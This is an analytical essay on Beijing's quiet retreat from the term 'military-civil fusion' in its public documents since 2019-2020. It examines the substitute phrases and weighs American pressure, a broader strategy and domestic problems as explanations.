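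Alibaba had won one ruling in its own case by the end of October. Congress had barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbies for a listed firm, and Washington's biggest lobbying firms had rushed to drop their Chinese clients. On October 26 a federal judge in San Jose ordered the administration to stop enforcing that ban against companies lobbying for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The ruling on the ban is separate from the question of whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

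## Has Beijing stopped using the term, and why?

Beijing has dropped "military-civil fusion" from most, but not all, of its leading public documents. Most of the change happened between mid-2019 and the end of 2020.

| Date | Document | Use of 军民融合 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 12th Five-Year Plan | Four times |
| 2014–2019 | Annual government work reports | In every report |
| 2015 | Defense white paper | Has its own subsection |
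| 2016 | 13th Five-Year Plan | Ten times |
| July 2019 | Defense white paper | A passing mention |
| May 2020 | Government work report | Absent |
| October 2020 | Party recommendations for the 14th plan | Absent |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan outline | Absent |
| October 2022 | Party Charter, as revised | Still present |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan outline | Absent |

The counts for 2011 and 2016 come from CSIS. The Wire China, a business news site, also found at least ten uses in the 13th plan. The four-character Chinese term does not appear in the running text of the 14th outline, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要* (2021), or in Xinhua's text of the 15th.

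In a 2020 South China Morning Post article, *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, Matt Ho noted that the premier's work report had left out the term for the first time since 2014. According to Martinson, Xi Jinping seems to have last used it in public in 2019. Xi left it out of his report to the 2022 Party Congress, although he had used it in a congress report before.

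The Chinese text of the 2019 white paper mentions the "strategic requirements" of military-civil fusion once, in a section on the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which handled space and cyber operations. The official English version has "aligning civil and military endeavors" instead. Martinson calls this a mistranslation. It was probably deliberate, because official translators already had a standard English name for the policy.

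### What remained

The Party Charter still lists military-civil fusion among seven strategies the Party has promised to carry out. The analyst Erik Quam pointed out that delegates kept the term when they revised the Charter in 2022.

The organizations survived too. Martinson found references to the office of Xi's Commission as late as 2022. Shandong's provincial commission and Hainan's fusion office were still operating in 2025, and Fujian's government website still lists a similar office.

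Guangdong province's 14th Five-Year Plan outline, published in January 2021, contains almost nothing about fusion in its main text, but an appendix lists a "14th Five Year Plan for the Deep Development of MCF" that provincial officials intended to issue. Nobody has published that plan. Martinson infers that other provinces wrote similar plans and that a national version "almost certainly" exists. The inference is reasonable, since provinces usually copy Beijing's planning, but it is based on a single line in the appendix.

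Some organizations have removed the term from their names. In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the PLA Navy's submarine academy founded the Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF, which has fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. It is now called the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology, and Martinson reports that it still uses civilian staff and equipment for naval projects. At a deep-sea research institute in Hainan, by contrast, one employee's stated duties include "work related to military-civil fusion".

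Companies have also hidden the term "military-civil fusion". In 2024 The Wire China looked at how listed firms named one of their shareholders, the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund. The fund dates from 2018, and its largest shareholders are the finance ministry and two state-owned defense groups. In recent shareholder reports, at least 18 of the firms had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name or replaced them with asterisks. Deleting them leaves "National Industry Investment Fund", and no company is registered under that name.

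The most likely motive is fear of American sanctions, and the companies could have acted on their own. But the market regulator would not ordinarily let a firm list an unregistered entity as a shareholder, so Chinese authorities seem to have at least tolerated the practice. The fund had 99 active investments at the time.

### The phrases that took its place

The main substitute is "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), which means roughly that economic, technological and military planning should work as one system. Xi was already using the phrase in 2017, when officials were still loudly promoting fusion, so they didn't invent it to hide the older term's disappearance, though it may have become useful for that later.

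The phrase has since become more prominent. In the 14th outline it appears within a chapter called "Promoting the simultaneous rise of defense strength and economic strength", while in the 15th it is part of a chapter title.

Both chapters describe policies that could easily have been called military-civil fusion. The 14th outline calls for joint military and civilian innovation, shared research facilities, two-way transfer of research results and common standards. It also names AI, quantum technology and biology among the fields for "coordinated military-civilian development" (军民统筹发展). Much of this repeats the paragraph on fusion in the 2017 AI plan.

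The 15th outline goes further in one respect, calling for a "green channel" to bring frontier civilian technology into military use under the slogan 民参军, "civilians join the military [sector]". It also calls for "efficient fusion" of new productive forces and new combat capabilities, using the same word for fusion, 融合, as in 军民融合. The drafters kept both "military-civil" and "fusion" but never put them next to each other.

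The 15th outline, though, no longer names AI in its chapter on military-civilian cooperation. The chapter on the armed forces calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. The passage on "AI Plus" covers science, industry, culture, welfare and government, but omits defense, as did the State Council's 2025 AI policy. The AI chapters mention no link between the companies and the PLA.

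American officials still use the term. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, describes a Party resolution of July 2024 as seeking to "spur military-civilian fusion" by reforming defense science and industry. That wording is evidence of how the Pentagon classifies the reforms, not of whether Beijing still uses the term. The Pentagon has a legal reason to keep using it, since it appears in the law behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies.

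In a 2021 discussion on the website ChinaFile, Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense economy, asked what outsiders should call a policy that the Chinese government had stopped naming. He suggested that "civil-military integration" might be more appropriate, but that term would bring back the confusion between the old policy and the new one.

### Did American pressure cause the silence?

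Martinson argues that Beijing hid the policy because American criticism had made openness too damaging. If he is right, use of the term should have declined after the criticism began, while the organizations kept operating. The wording should also have changed most where foreigners were likely to read it.

Most of the evidence fits this explanation. The premier's first work report without the term came four months after Secretary of State Pompeo's speech on the subject. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, by Alex Stone and P. W. Singer (Defense One, 2021), reports that the National Bureau of Statistics began collecting "MCF development data" in key provinces around June 2020 and said it would keep the results secret for national security reasons. Officials were therefore still measuring fusion, under that name, about a month after the premier had stopped mentioning it.

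Liza Tobin, who was director for China at the White House National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had deliberately talked about fusion much more. "We made it radioactive," she said. Her account is good evidence of Washington's intentions but weaker evidence of Beijing's motives, and she has some interest in believing that the policy worked.

The 2019 white paper could have been a reaction to general American concern, especially as the Chinese text kept the term and only the English dropped it. Beijing published it in July, three months before Vice President Pence's speech and well before the sanctions of 2020, so it cannot have been a reaction to either. But American pressure had started earlier. In the ChinaFile discussion, Emily Weinstein notes that the US Department of Energy restricted exports to a Chinese nuclear company in 2018,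 citing the diversion of civilian technology to military use. The white paper is still weak evidence either way, because official English had always been milder than the Chinese and the premier's work report had used the term that March.

The Foreign Ministry's statements are stronger evidence against the idea that Beijing was trying to hide the policy. Its spokespeople were still defending the policy by name in January 2021, after the work report and the Party's recommendations had both dropped the term. The Charter also counts against the idea, because the Party kept the term there in 2022 when it had a convenient chance to delete it. Perhaps its leaders thought deleting the term would attract more attention than keeping it, or did not want to remove a strategy so closely tied to Xi.

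"Concealment" is therefore only partly accurate. Beijing appears to have dropped a label that had become damaging, and it has withheld detailed plans and data that it might once have published. But it has not hidden the policy's existence. The 15th outline has a public chapter on military-civilian cooperation, so Martinson overstates the case when he writes that the state took "the whole initiative into the shadows".

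### A broader strategy

Stone and Singer suggest another reading, that fusion may have finished its first stage, building institutions, and moved on to the next. They base this on the recommendations for the 14th plan, which the Party's Central Committee issued in October 2020. The recommendations used the phrase "unity between the PLA and the people", an echo of Mao, but kept most of the content of fusion. The Central Committee still wanted to reform the defense industry, set common standards, build large defense projects and strengthen the system for mobilizing the country in wartime. It also repeated Xi's long-term goal of a unified strategic system.

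If this account is right, the successor phrase should predate the American campaign and become more prominent with each five-year plan, as it has. The change should also come when one plan gives way to the next, which roughly fits the term's disappearance in 2020, the last year of the 13th Five-Year Plan.

This account explains the secrecy less well. A government that had completed one stage of a national strategy would normally announce it and would have no reason to keep the statistics secret. A company would not need to put asterisks in the name of a state fund, and the provincial bodies would probably have taken the new name by now. Stone and Singer do not rely on this account alone, since they too attribute the silence partly to American criticism.

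The two explanations complement each other. By 2020 Beijing already had a broader phrase that meant much the same to Chinese officials but very little to American ones, so it lost almost nothing at home by dropping the older term.

### Trouble at home

A third possibility is that Beijing stopped advertising fusion because it was going badly. If so, we would expect the silence to follow some failure, and officials to have lowered their goals or reorganized the bodies in charge.

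Fusion certainly had problems, including low private participation and the stalled law on fusion. Peter Wood, another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion, said fusion needs a degree of transparency and private involvement that has repeatedly tested what the Party will accept. The problems have lasted. The 15th outline still calls for better weapons procurement and common military and civilian standards, both of which the Commission was working on in 2018. According to the Department of War, the Party's 2024 resolution promised more investigations into collusion between the public and private sectors.

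But the same problems existed in 2017, when officials talked about fusion constantly, so poor results do not explain why they went quiet in 2020. The goals have not become more modest either. These domestic problems probably made it easier to drop a slogan that had promised so much, but there is little sign that they were the main cause.

### Has the policy itself been cut back?

Fusion offices have not closed, state investment has not ended, and calls for cooperation have not disappeared from the plans, at least not on a scale visible from outside. We would expect all three if Beijing had abandoned the policy along with the name. In 2020 Cheung told Ho that fusion remained "a top priority for the Xi regime", and the later record supports him.

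The surviving offices are weaker evidence of an active policy than they seem, however, because government offices often outlast their purpose. An entry on Fujian's website shows only that an office exists on paper, and even a working office may do little besides hold meetings. The fund's investments and the new green channel are better evidence, though the green channel is still only an instruction. Data on budgets, contracts and the number of private suppliers would settle the question, but Beijing does not publish enough to show whether cooperation has grown or shrunk since 2019. A partial retreat in some fields or provinces is possible, but a general one is very unlikely.

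### Can analysts still rely on authoritative documents?

Martinson argues that if Beijing could remove a national strategy that Xi personally championed from its documents, it could remove anything, and that outsiders should doubt "almost every authoritative party-state document", especially on defense. He also warns against comparing one Five-Year Plan with the next, a mistake he says he has made himself.

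His best example is a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in July 2013 about making China a maritime power. Xinhua's summary gave no hint that the plan involved the navy. Staff at Xiamen University later put the full text online by mistake, and it showed that the editors had cut an important point, Xi's call for faster modernization of the navy.

Another example is weaker. The 13th and 15th outlines have a section on safeguarding China's maritime rights, but the 14th does not. Martinson points out that China became more aggressive toward the Philippines in the years when the section was missing. However, the 14th outline still promises to "resolutely safeguard" those rights, at the end of a section on global ocean governance. An analyst who compared only the headings would have missed this promise.

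Similarly, the term 军民融合 (military-civil fusion) does not appear in the 14th and 15th outlines, but their defense chapters contain most of the policy. Beijing cannot easily leave out the substance too, because it uses the outlines to instruct ministries and provinces. It can put the details in unpublished plans, as Guangdong apparently did, which makes the policy's scale much harder to judge.

Martinson also relies on official sources for his evidence that fusion survives, which he found in the Charter, a provincial appendix and government websites. This evidence supports a narrower rule than the one he proposes. If Beijing leaves a policy out of a document, that is weak evidence that it has given the policy up, but what it includes is still good evidence of what it wants officials to do. The rule also applies to hawks, since a missing phrase does not prove that a secret program exists. The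 case that fusion continues is convincing only because so many other traces of it remain.
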